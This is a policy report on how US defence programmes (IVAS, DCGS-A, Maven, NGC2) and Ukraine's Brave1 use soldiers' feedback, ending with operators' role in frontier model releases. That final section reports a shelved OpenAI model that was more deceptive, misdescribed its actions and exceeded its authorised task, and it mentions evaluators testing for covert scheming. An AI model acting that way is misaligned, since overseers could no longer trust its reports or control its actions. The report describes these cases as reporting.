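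Each programme received a score on five equally weighted dimensions. Four covered how the Pentagon bought the software and how the contractor developed it, including signs of regular contact with users. The fifth covered results, such as official test findings, how willingly people adopted the software and how much training they needed. All the evidence came from public sources, such as press releases, government reports and news articles.

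The highest totals went to TITAN, an Army ground station for intelligence and targeting, to KRADOS, the air operations software from Kessel Run, and to the Army headset and its successor. DCGS-A, an Army intelligence system, and JBC-P, which tracks friendly forces, were among the lowest. Programmes that scored well on buying and development generally scored well on results too. AFATDS, the Army's artillery software, was one exception because it had traditional contractors but did well on development practice and results. Ratanaphruks credits the human factors specialists and soldiers who took part in its development.

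Ratanaphruks reports that programmes with modern acquisition methods have higher total scores, but this conclusion is partly circular because the totals include points for using those methods. Comparing the first four dimensions with results avoids this problem. However, the comparison covers only ten programmes, and a contractor that is good at publicity may leave more signs of user engagement than one that engages users without publicising it. Ratanaphruks acknowledges that new programmes may score well because they have had less time to accumulate bad reports.

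The headset shows how badly such signs can mislead. It ranked near the top because the programme appeared to be performing well under its new contractor, although its results score would probably have been lower before the change. By then the Army had stopped work on the headset, and its successor had no record in the field. The study is a reasonable way to choose programmes for a closer look, but it can't establish whether a soldier's complaint changed anything because it doesn't include any complaints.

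### IVAS: many surveys and no pass mark

The headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), projects maps, sensor images and other information into a soldier's line of sight. The Army developed it with Microsoft through what it called soldier-centred design. Designers met soldiers in small studies, then tested each new set of functions in a large field event. By the time the third version was in development, more than 1,000 soldiers had given nearly 100,000 hours of feedback, according to Shephard Media's *IVAS programme has made major progress, says US Army Chief of Staff*.

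The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) examined how the Army used soldiers' feedback. The auditors reviewed 56 questions from a survey at a field event in April 2021. The Pentagon blacked out the soldiers' answers in the public version, but the auditors described them as both positive and negative. The Army had used such surveys to change the headset, but had never decided how favourable the answers needed to be before buying it.

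The auditors asked several officials what level of soldier acceptance would be enough. Army Futures Command, which oversees modernisation, inferred that soldiers accepted the headset if it helped them do their job "better and quicker". The deputy programme manager referred the auditors to the product description, but they found no measure of acceptance in it. They warned that the Army might spend up to $21.88 billion, the contract's ceiling, on equipment that soldiers would not want to use.

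The auditors recommended that the Army require all programmes to define suitable levels of user acceptance, that the headset's managers set such levels before the next field event, and that the Army's acquisition chief check the results against them before production. The acquisition chief rejected the first recommendation, partly agreed to the second and accepted the third. Because he could not reasonably check results against levels that nobody had set, the auditors left all three unresolved.

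He objected that soldiers had also been slow to accept night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses, and that tiredness, bad weather or fondness for old equipment can lower a survey score. He did not think acceptance could be measured objectively. He also called the $21.88 billion figure misleading because it was a ten-year ceiling that included possible sales to other services and countries. According to Defense Daily, Christine Wormuth, then the Army secretary, told senators that the inspector general had exaggerated, and she described soldier-centred design as a strength.

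These are good reasons to set a pass mark carefully. The Army could survey soldiers only after they have had time to learn the headset, ask them to compare it with the equipment they already carry, and measure their performance as well as their opinions. For example, it might require that after two weeks' practice at least 70 per cent of soldiers would choose the headset for a night patrol, and that their squads hit at least as many targets as before. The inspector general wanted each programme to set its own pass mark, not the whole Army to share one. The Army's position was also odd, because the design method it praised was supposed to tie the programme's success directly to whether soldiers accepted the product.

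The comparison with horses fits this headset poorly because soldiers' complaints were consistent with their shooting results. Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them* reports that in 2022 the Pentagon's testers found that soldiers wearing the first version hit fewer targets, and hit them more slowly, than with their existing equipment. Some also had headaches, eye strain or motion sickness.

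The Army eventually decided not to field the first 10,000 headsets. It told Task & Purpose in June 2026 that it did so because of what soldiers said and because reliability was "not acceptable". It made the decision after buying the headsets, although the Pentagon's 2020 testing instruction described middle-tier programmes like this one as a chance to "fly before you buy".

An agreed pass mark for soldiers' approval might not have saved the programme, because approval could not have made the technology ready. Malone (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Ms. Carmen Malone, Assistant Inspector General for Audit* that the Army's rapidly changing requirements had pushed the headset towards immature technology, which led to redesigns, delays and higher costs. But a pass mark could have forced the Army to face the problem when it had a few hundred headsets instead of 10,000.

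Microsoft handed the contract to the defence company Anduril in April 2025. That month the Army cancelled an operational assessment of the third version and gave up plans to test, produce or field any more, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The more than 400 prototypes of that version had better sensors and were more reliable, but cost too much to produce in quantity. The Army has used them on the Mexican border and as stand-ins for the successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command.

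Defense Daily's *Army Taps Anduril, Rivet For IVAS Follow-On* reported that the Army had picked Anduril and Rivet, a start-up, to build prototypes of the IVAS successor. The Army planned to run this programme on the middle-tier acquisition pathway too, where GAO found no requirement for user feedback during testing.

### DCGS-A: units that asked for something else

The intelligence system near the bottom of the ten-programme ranking failed differently. Its users volunteered written feedback through the proper channel and asked to use another product.

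The Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A) was a set of databases and tools for analyzing what an enemy was doing and might do next. In Afghanistan, units hunting for roadside bombs complained that it was slow, and many wanted Palantir's commercial software. Units can formally request equipment they lack by sending headquarters an operational needs statement. A November 2011 memo from the 82nd Airborne Division, obtained by The Washington Times (2012), described hard problems that took several days with existing tools and a few hours with Palantir's. The Washington Times reported in December 2012 that two congressmen had counted at least 13 deploying units that had requested commercial software.

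The Army's test command surveyed soldiers who used Palantir and finished a report on 25 April 2012. Officials then ordered recipients to destroy it and issued a replacement dated 25 May, which was less favourable to Palantir. The Washington Times reported in November 2012 that an internal investigation under Lieutenant General William Grisoli had found no intent to deceive. In written answers to TheBlaze (2014), the Army said it had issued the order to make sure the report "properly reflected the strengths and weaknesses of Palantir". The investigator had not found that anyone was improperly promoting DCGS-A.

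Even if everyone acted in good faith, destroying the original was a bad way to correct it, because an overseer needs both versions to see which of the soldiers' comments the editors removed. The test command also criticized the Army's system. In August 2012 its commander reported to the Army's chief of staff that DCGS-A was "not suitable" and "not survivable", and effective only with significant limitations, according to memo extracts that The Washington Times published that month.

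The Army denied that it was blocking requests. A spokesman told The Washington Times (2013) that the Army was filling units' needs statements for Palantir and would continue to, and that two brigades had not received it because their deployments were cancelled. Route Fifty's *Resistance to DCGS-A persists* (2015) reported that the Army was still deciding requests case by case. Pentagon officials argued that Palantir could not intercept electronic signals or analyse drone footage as DCGS-A could. Special operations units replied that the existing systems did not meet their needs.

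Both sides may have been right, since officials were comparing lists of functions while analysts were comparing how long a job took. The public evidence is also lopsided, because much of it reached the press during a campaign by Duncan Hunter, a congressman who backed the units' requests, and it doesn't include a full count of requests, refusals and delays. But the Army was judging requests to bypass a system it had spent years building, which gave it a reason to find fault with the alternative. A reply from somebody with no stake in DCGS-A would have been easier to trust.

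Palantir sued in 2016, claiming that the Army's efforts had cost about $6 billion over more than 15 years and had failed. As a rival, it had an interest in saying so. It won a ruling that the Pentagon must consider commercial products before developing its own, according to Defense Daily's *Landmark ruling gives Palantir second shot at providing Army's data management system*.

In 2018 the Army tested two vendors' products before awarding a contract. Testers measured the products' performance, then watched operational units use both at Fort Bliss in Texas, according to DOT&E. By 2023 the Army was replacing the old data store with a cloud-based one. Ratanaphruks judges that the move to a more software-minded vendor and newer development methods has largely dealt with the usability problems. The users were apparently right about much of this, but the change came some years after they had asked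 for it, and after a vendor had sued.

### Five measures of a working channel

An overseer of the brigade's targeting tool could look for the problems of both programmes, and some others, with five measures.

| Measure | How to count it | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reply rate | Inputs that received a reasoned answer by the deadline, as a share of all inputs | Requests that disappear |
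| Safety repair rate | Safety-critical faults repaired before fielding, as a share of all those reported | Polite answers with no repair |
| Traceable changes | Changes in each version that someone can link to an operator's input | Consultation beside a plan that nobody alters |
| Acceptance | Trained users' ratings and performance, against levels set before the trial | A purchase that goes ahead whatever users think |
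| Requests for another product | How many, how long each took, and who decided | Officials who protect their own system |

As in the draft user agreement, a repair should count only after the user who reported the fault has tried it. With a trained model, the developer should also test every later version for the fault, because retraining can bring it back.

Changes that can be traced to operator input are the hardest to count accurately. GAO found in August 2026 that the Army's effort to modernise its battlefield networks collects user feedback and makes changes as the market and the products evolve. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of the changes came from users. The developer may already have planned a change when an officer asked for it, so the backlog should record when each item first appeared and who raised it.

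Suppose the brigade's operators submit 120 inputs before the tool is due to enter service. The programme office answers 90 of them on time, so the reply rate is 90 ÷ 120, or 75 per cent. Twelve of the 120 describe safety-critical faults, such as the tool ranking an old sighting as high as a fresh one. The developer repairs five of these before fielding, so the safety repair rate is 5 ÷ 12, or about 42 per cent.

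A monthly report that gave only the 75 per cent reply rate would make the channel look more effective than it is, because the rate counts a refusal, or a promise to look into something next year, as much as a repair. It also gives a question about map colours the same weight as a fault that could kill somebody. Only a tenth of the inputs are safety-critical faults, so the office could ignore all 12, answer the other 108 and report 90 per cent. It could also raise its present rate from 75 to 90 per cent by answering 18 more easy questions, and the same seven faults would still go into the field.

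The reply rate is still worth keeping, because people who never hear back tend to stop reporting. An overseer should therefore be suspicious if inputs fall from 120 to 40 while the reply rate climbs. The tool may have improved, or the officers may have given up and gone back to asking for sighting times by radio. The overseer can find out by interviewing a few officers who have reported nothing.

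The safety repair rate is also open to manipulation. If the programme office reclassifies four of the seven unrepaired faults as minor, the rate becomes 5 ÷ 8, or 63 per cent, without any new code. The office should therefore not classify the faults. Either the operator who reports a fault or the military lawyer who speaks for civilians could do so, and the office could record its disagreement. With only 12 cases, one more repair changes the rate by eight percentage points, so small changes mean little.

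A list of the seven remaining faults would be more useful to the brigade commander than any percentage. The office may have switched off the affected function for two of them, leaving five that officers could still encounter. One of those might be a rare crash that delays work by a minute, and another might send a missile at the wrong truck.

A commander who fields the tool anyway may have good reasons, but fixing its problems later can be expensive. Malone told the subcommittee that the Navy declared its MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone ready for initial operations with problems from testing unresolved. The Navy then spent $83.1 million retrofitting two of the drones and still has deficiencies to correct.

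### Who does the counting

If the programme office compiled these figures alone, it would be grading its own work. An office can also collect damning test results and do nothing, as happened with the Patriot's identification fault, so someone outside it has to be able to ask why. For large Pentagon programmes, that is mainly the job of DOT&E, whose director approves operational test plans and reports on the results.

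The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth's memo of 27 May, cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year. The office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Some accounts give the starting number as 126 civilians because they count all authorised posts, including vacant ones.

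GAO examined the effects in 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that civilian posts had recovered to 45, but the office's oversight list had shrunk from 265 programmes to 173. Several factors contributed to the shorter list, so the staff cuts don't explain all of it. Even so, GAO found that the office had less capacity to oversee the remaining programmes, and the office's staff reported that they each had more to cover.

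The office also lost senior civilians who could deal with generals on roughly equal terms. A letter to GAO published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) quotes the finding that their removal affected how relevant the services considered the office. That loss could matter as much as the numbers. A junior analyst may find the same fault in a targeting tool as a senior official, but is less likely to persuade a general to delay fielding the tool.

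The office's coverage is thinnest on the middle tier, the pathway that IVAS used. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to watch more of these programmes, but in February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110. The office also concluded in 2023 that it needed new guidance for testing AI systems, and a much smaller staff now has to produce that guidance.

Outsiders can see less of what the office finds, too. On 30 July 2026 its director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports to readers with a military identity card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports and identify American weaknesses. That risk is real because the reports describe weapons' failings, but they were also one of the public's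 two main sources on whether major weapons work, alongside GAO's yearly assessment. DOT&E has promised to cover the IVAS successor in future annual reports. The soldiers who complained about the first headset may be able to read them, but most taxpayers probably won't.

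## Developers and operators working side by side

Test reports and audits can take months to reach a developer. Some units shorten the wait by having a company's engineers sit with them, watch them work and change the software before the next exercise. Hannah Hunt, a former chief of staff at Kessel Run, wrote for the Atlantic Council think tank that requesting and receiving users' comments through formal exercises can take up to 180 days. She would prefer regular interviews that take a couple of hours of a soldier's week.

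### One turn of the cycle

Suppose an engineer from the company spends a week watching the brigade's targeting officers work. On Monday he sees one of them radio a drone crew to ask when they last saw a truck. He writes down what she asked, which version of the tool she was using and how long the call took. That evening he and the product owner rank the day's notes, putting anything that could get the wrong people killed at the top. The programmers then make the tool show the age of each sighting and move older ones down the list. They run the new version on recorded missions and scan the code for security flaws. The following week the same officer tries it, and if she still has to radio the crew, the team keeps working on the problem.

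The engineer learned of the problem without anyone filing a complaint. The officer may have made that call so often that she no longer thought of it as a fault in the tool. He also saw why she needed the time, so he is less likely to just add a timestamp without changing the ranking. But he sees only the shifts he sits through, and officers may use the tool more carefully when its maker is watching.

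Developers and operators can work together only as fast as the slowest step allows. Adding a new label to the screen may take a day, but retraining and retesting a model may take weeks, and the next realistic exercise may be three months away.

### Maven and the 18th Airborne Corps

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to search drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, puts many sources of intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and carries each one through the steps that lead to a strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, shaped the system.

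The Army first gave Maven's head, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, an intelligence brigade to work with, but he wanted to link intelligence more closely to the units that fire. He found a partner in Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps's officer for AI in artillery. They worked in 90-day cycles timed to the Scarlet Dragon exercise series. Soldiers, developers and testers went through the whole sequence together: finding a possible target, checking that it was lawful, choosing a unit and firing. They began with simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them the system and noted which features helped or annoyed them. Some went with the corps on deployments abroad.

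The contracts let O'Callaghan set goals for each cycle instead of fixed requirements. At least 21 companies took part, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. One contractor, ECS Federal, added and dropped companies as needed, and two companies sometimes competed on the same task. The corps's commander, General Erik Kurilla, judged progress more by how efficiently his staff handled targets than by whether the software had reached its planned milestones.

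Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed. Although it still worked, they told the developers, who improved it for different conditions. At other times, operators switched an algorithm off when its accuracy dropped. The Kabul airlift mainly showed that close contact between operators and developers speeds up repairs. The weather problem is better evidence that this contact also uncovers faults, although Probasco gives no figures for accuracy before or after the change.

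The best-known result is that the corps's targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

That ratio is hard to interpret. The study doesn't define its measure of performance, and it compares an exercise with a war two decades apart, during which satellites and networks improved a great deal. It also leaves unclear whether the 20 included the companies' engineers. The corps supplied the data and access under an agreement with the researchers, and most of the interviewees had helped to build the system. The corps very probably did need far fewer people, but nobody tried the same software without engineers in the room, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from having them there.

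Army leaders hope firing units will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people shared these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Engineers who watch operators work at that pace should ask whether the operators still examine the targets, as well as whether the buttons are in the right place.

The staff figures leave out some of the arrangement's costs. Some companies worked before they had a contract, and some took part at a loss, which a start-up often can't afford. The move towards artillery also took money that the intelligence community had expected to spend on its own analysts. The arrangement also depended heavily on O'Callaghan, who understood artillery, AI and contracting. Probasco doesn't describe any right for soldiers to get an answer, so a less interested successor could have kept the exercises but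 stopped listening. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general praised the Maven team's contract management but wanted the team to document its methods.

### From one corps to 100,000 users

Maven has since spread across the armed forces. In September 2025 the Marine Corps bought a licence that covers all Marines, according to *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2025). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, during the conflict with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That figure measures pace and doesn't show how many of the targets were the right ones.

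In a memo of 9 March 2026, Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, with its own budget line, by the end of September. Probasco had doubts about the timing. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), she said that Maven had succeeded because it had "very little structure", and that it would have grown more slowly as a formal programme. But she also thought that the services had neglected training and maintenance because Maven lacked that formal status.

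Officials could not hold Maven's vendors to weekly deliveries because of the same flexibility that Probasco admired. The loose arrangement suited a corps with a determined colonel and engineers on hand, but it works poorly for a unit that has neither and still needs the vendor to deliver.

Most new users will learn Maven in a classroom. The Army is preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. Providing one engineer for every 20 users, a modest ratio by the standards of Scarlet Dragon, would now take 5,000 engineers.

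Stanley still wants soldiers to shape the product. According to heise online's *Palantir*, he thinks developers should aim for about 80 per cent success at first, let soldiers use the system, and improve it using their "very aggressive" feedback. That seems reasonable for a tool that drafts supply requests. But in a targeting tool, 80 per cent could mean that one suggestion in five is wrong, so soldiers should use early versions only on a practice range.

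### A prototype in eight weeks

The Army tried the same method on a larger scale with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which is meant to replace separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with shared data and applications. In July 2025, the Army awarded a $100 million prototype agreement to a team led by Anduril that included Palantir and Microsoft. In the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, the general in charge of modernisation promised to put soldiers "at the center of design".

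Anduril said it had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after the award. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado then tried new versions at events planned for every month until March 2026. Engineers sat in tanks and next to howitzers, and the head of one software company told The Washington Times (2026) that her teams were with the soldiers seven days a week. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that the Army has also updated its statement of what the system must do twice since May 2024, both times drawing on lessons from tests.

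On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a memo that called for treating it as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 still to be assessed. In the memo, quoted by ExecutiveGov, Chiulli complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

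Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said the team had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army sort and reduce the weaknesses.

Garciga has a point, since a security review of a prototype should find flaws, and this one found them early. Palantir's answer may be accurate too, but it barely addresses the memo's complaints, which were about access across the whole system and about other companies' applications. The soldiers would have been unlikely to report these flaws, because an officer who can open every file finds the system convenient and can't see from her tablet that nobody is keeping a log.

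By August 2026 the Army had new checks in place. Officials told Axios, in *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system, and that scanning continues afterwards. In a recent test, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it while investigators looked into the cause. These measures address the memo's criticism of unchecked applications, but they do less to address its criticism about users, because monitoring what an application does is different from recording which secret files a person has opened.

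An early version made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. After commanders pressed the vendors, soldiers could log in once while further security checks ran in the background. An engineer who knew only the security rules, or only what the soldiers wanted, might not have found a solution that met both needs.

### What happened in the desert

In late July 2026, about 10,000 soldiers took NGC2 to the Mojave Desert for ten days of mock combat. Soldiers in the field liked the live tracking of friendly units and some of the AI applications, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). But equipment overheated, connections dropped fairly often and some applications lacked data the soldiers needed. Some units kept antennas working by cooling them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others kept whiteboard maps in case the tablets failed.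 General Christopher LaNeve, the acting Army chief of staff, said the Army would drop any product that did not perform as advertised, though officials named none.

The Army declared the system ready to expand on 29 July, too soon for the exercise's lessons to have led to many repairs. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the division, called the system "functional but not optimized" in DVIDS's *Army leaders*. I Corps, a headquarters in Washington state, is next in line for the system.

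Three weeks later GAO reported that the Army had no estimate of NGC2's lifetime cost and no schedule showing which units would get it after 2027. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division costs more than $1 billion. The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. At the same price, the divisions alone would cost over $11 billion, although lighter divisions should cost less. The Army had improved the product by listening to soldiers every month, but their feedback couldn't establish whether it could afford to equip them all.

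### From 100 hours to 15

In a much smaller example, the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force built an agent with the 101st Airborne Division's cyber officers, working in a tent at their base. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the task force, said in November 2026 that the agent had cut one of the officers' workflows from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk. His team also built a tool for officials at the football World Cup that cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

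An 85 per cent reduction is plausible for work that is mostly reading and copying between systems. Hetrick's figure suggests that a small team can find such a task by sitting with the people who do it. But his own team built the agent, and he didn't say how he measured the reduction. It isn't clear whether the 100 hours were one officer's labour or the time from start to finish, or how many runs he averaged.

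The missing error rate matters more. Suppose the agent does take 15 hours, but another section spends 30 hours checking its work. The saving falls from 85 hours to 55, which is still large. If nobody checks and the agent misses one intrusion that an officer would have caught, the division may be worse off. A fair test would give the same set of past cases to officers with and without the agent, count all hours, including checking, and compare what each group missed.

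### Ukraine's direct orders

Ukraine lets front-line units deal with manufacturers much more directly. Since 2025 they have been able to use points to order drones and other equipment on Brave1 Market, an online shop run by the government's defence technology organisation. Units earn points by uploading video of their strikes for officials to check. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that about 400 drone units were taking part, up from 95 in August.

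This gives operators a power that no American user agreement offers. A battalion that finds a drone useless stops ordering it, and the maker loses sales without anyone writing a requirement or answering a complaint. A manufacturer can also learn from the changes units make in their workshops.

The government still decides what earns points, which affects what units want to buy. By autumn 2025 it had raised the reward for killing an infantryman from six points to 12, giving crews more reason to hunt soldiers and to order the drones that do this best. Units that are already good at recorded strikes can buy more equipment, while a crew whose useful work is hard to film may fall behind. Civilians near the front have no say in the scheme.

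Ukrainian operators also supply data for training AI. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. In January 2026 Brave1 and Palantir opened a secure "Dataroom" where developers can train and test models on battlefield data, at first mainly to detect and intercept enemy drones.

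Footage on this scale shows developers conditions that no test range could reproduce. But supplying footage involves crews only slightly, since developers can train a model on a crew's video without asking the crew what it doesn't show. Old footage can also mislead developers because both armies keep changing their camouflage and tactics, so developers still need crews to tell them which recordings no longer resemble the front.

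Other countries can copy only part of this. Ukrainian units use up cheap drones quickly, so the next batch can be different. A division that has just received a billion dollars' worth of radios and computers can't stop ordering them a month later.

### Speed against security review

Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, argued at the end of the desert exercise that the biggest risk to national security was moving too slowly. Soldiers who must fight with old radios in the meantime may well agree. But NGC2 shows where every friendly vehicle is, and an enemy who got into it unnoticed could do more damage than a few months' delay would.

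The two aims conflict less if a security specialist belongs to the team that sits with the unit. Ellis similarly told Axios that it would take forever to build the whole collection of software first and take it apart for security checks afterwards. The depth of the check can also depend on the change. In the brigade, a new colour for old sightings could go out after an automatic scan. A new source of data, a retrained model or a change in who can see what should wait for a person to approve it, even if the officers ask for it every day.

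### One unit's product for everyone

Engineers who spend a year with one division learn that division's habits. The 4th Infantry Division brought tanks and other armoured vehicles to the desert, and these vehicles can carry equipment that a soldier on foot can't. The Army partly allowed for this by having the 25th Infantry Division, a light force, test a rival version of NGC2 from Lockheed Martin.

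Then in June 2026 it picked Anduril to lead the data layer, which feeds information to all the applications (DefenseScoop, 2026). Lockheed now helps install Anduril's product. Some of what the 25th's soldiers taught Lockheed should still apply, such as which reports a platoon on foot needs first, but their detailed complaints about Lockheed's screens may be of little use now.

Officials and vendors also expect later units to adopt the system faster than the two test divisions did, so those units will have less time to change it. A good check would be to give each major version to an ordinary unit that had no part in the design and count the problems it reports in the first month. If the number is much higher than in the 4th Infantry Division, either the product fits its first users too closely or that division has learned to work around its faults. The helicopter regiment whose pilot directed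 its planning software didn't have this problem because it was building the software for itself.

### Whose staff the unit depends on

An engineer who is trying to help can hide a fault. For example, if he restarts a frozen server every morning before the officers arrive, they will report that the system is reliable. The Army seems to have seen this danger with NGC2, because it used fewer company staff at each exercise and planned for soldiers to run the May 2026 exercise largely by themselves. Other programmes could also have operators run at least one exercise in every few cycles largely by themselves.

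Depending on a company is harder to undo than depending on its engineers. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Maven became the military's main command platform, Palantir would be locked in for a decade. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar problem inside Maven, whose language features ran on Anthropic's Claude. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026 and ordered contractors to remove Claude, it had no easy replacement on its secret networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the Pentagon would never again rely on one model.

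The Army is spreading some of the work on NGC2. In October 2026 it awarded nine companies $93.6 million for applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). This makes a poor map or planning tool easier to replace, but all the applications will still depend on Anduril's data layer.

An engineer's employer also affects what he writes down. He has less reason to record that the officers would rather use a competitor's product than that a button is too small. Army units, for example, asked for Palantir's software instead of DCGS-A. The brigade should therefore keep the log of problems itself, let officers add to it without going through the engineer, and give any new supplier the full log.

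## Operators' part in releasing frontier models

The brigade can show officers its tool's map and ranking rules every two weeks. It has much less control over the frontier model that reads the scouts' messages, because the model's developer decides when to replace it with a new version. If the new version is worse at reading times in the messages, the officers will probably find out while using it.

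### How a developer decides

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages. During research, the company keeps a model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. When its own staff start using the model, the company tests alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers and users intend, and closely monitors the model's behaviour. Before customers get the model, the company adds protections against large-scale misuse and misalignment. An internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the board take part in the reviews. Anthropic and Google have published their own frameworks, which also leave the final decision to the company.

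The guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, would require developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually be as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power.

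OpenAI's tests led it to shelve at least one release. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the launch in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

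OpenAI gave up a flagship launch shortly before its developer conference, which is fair evidence that internal test results can outweigh a release date. It also slightly weakens the case for involving operators, because the company found, without their help, two faults that any operator would care about. But someone still had to decide how much of this behaviour was acceptable, and the answer depends on the work. A programmer may not mind an agent that runs an extra test without asking, but a control-room engineer can't accept one that opens an extra circuit breaker and leaves it out of its report.

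### Where an operator could come in

The easiest way for operators to help is probably to write tests. Suppose the brigade's officers invent 200 scout messages in the style of the real ones, which are secret, and send them to the developer with the correct times. The current model misreads four of them and the new one misreads 14, so the error rate rises from 2 to 7 per cent. The developer may still release the new model, which may be better at law, medicine and programming, but the developer could warn the army beforehand. The company that makes the tool could then delay the switch or check times with separate software.

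Tests cover only what somebody thought to check. Operators who try a model before its release may notice other faults, as soldiers did when one of Maven's algorithms performed worse in changing weather. The main difficulty is time, because the toolmaker first has to connect the new model to its product, and the officers then need a realistic exercise, which may be months away.

Operators could also advise on a staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few organisations before everyone else. For example, a hospital's engineers could point out that they can't patch an infusion pump themselves. If a model is good at finding flaws in such pumps, the manufacturer needs it before the hospital does.

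The right to approve a release is the hardest one to justify giving operators. An army brigade with that right would also be deciding for nurses who use the same model, and an army can already refuse to use a version it distrusts.

For now, the outsiders with formal access inside OpenAI are safety researchers. On 16 November 2026 the company signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in the newsletter thezvi, Apollo will have a team of six in the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The newsletter describes the agreements as welcome but weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

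A developer could offer operators similar terms. The assessors can't replace operators, because Apollo checks whether models could covertly work against their developers, and a model that passes may still give answers that a tired officer misreads. Operators could also check the assumptions in a safety case. If a developer's argument relies on a person reviewing each action, an officer who has about a minute per target can say whether that happens.

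### What Executive Order 14409 provides

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Donald Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. An early draft would have made government review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Under a later draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of access.

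The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is milder. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA is the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects secret networks.

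In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order sets no length for the partners' early access. It also expressly rules out being read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

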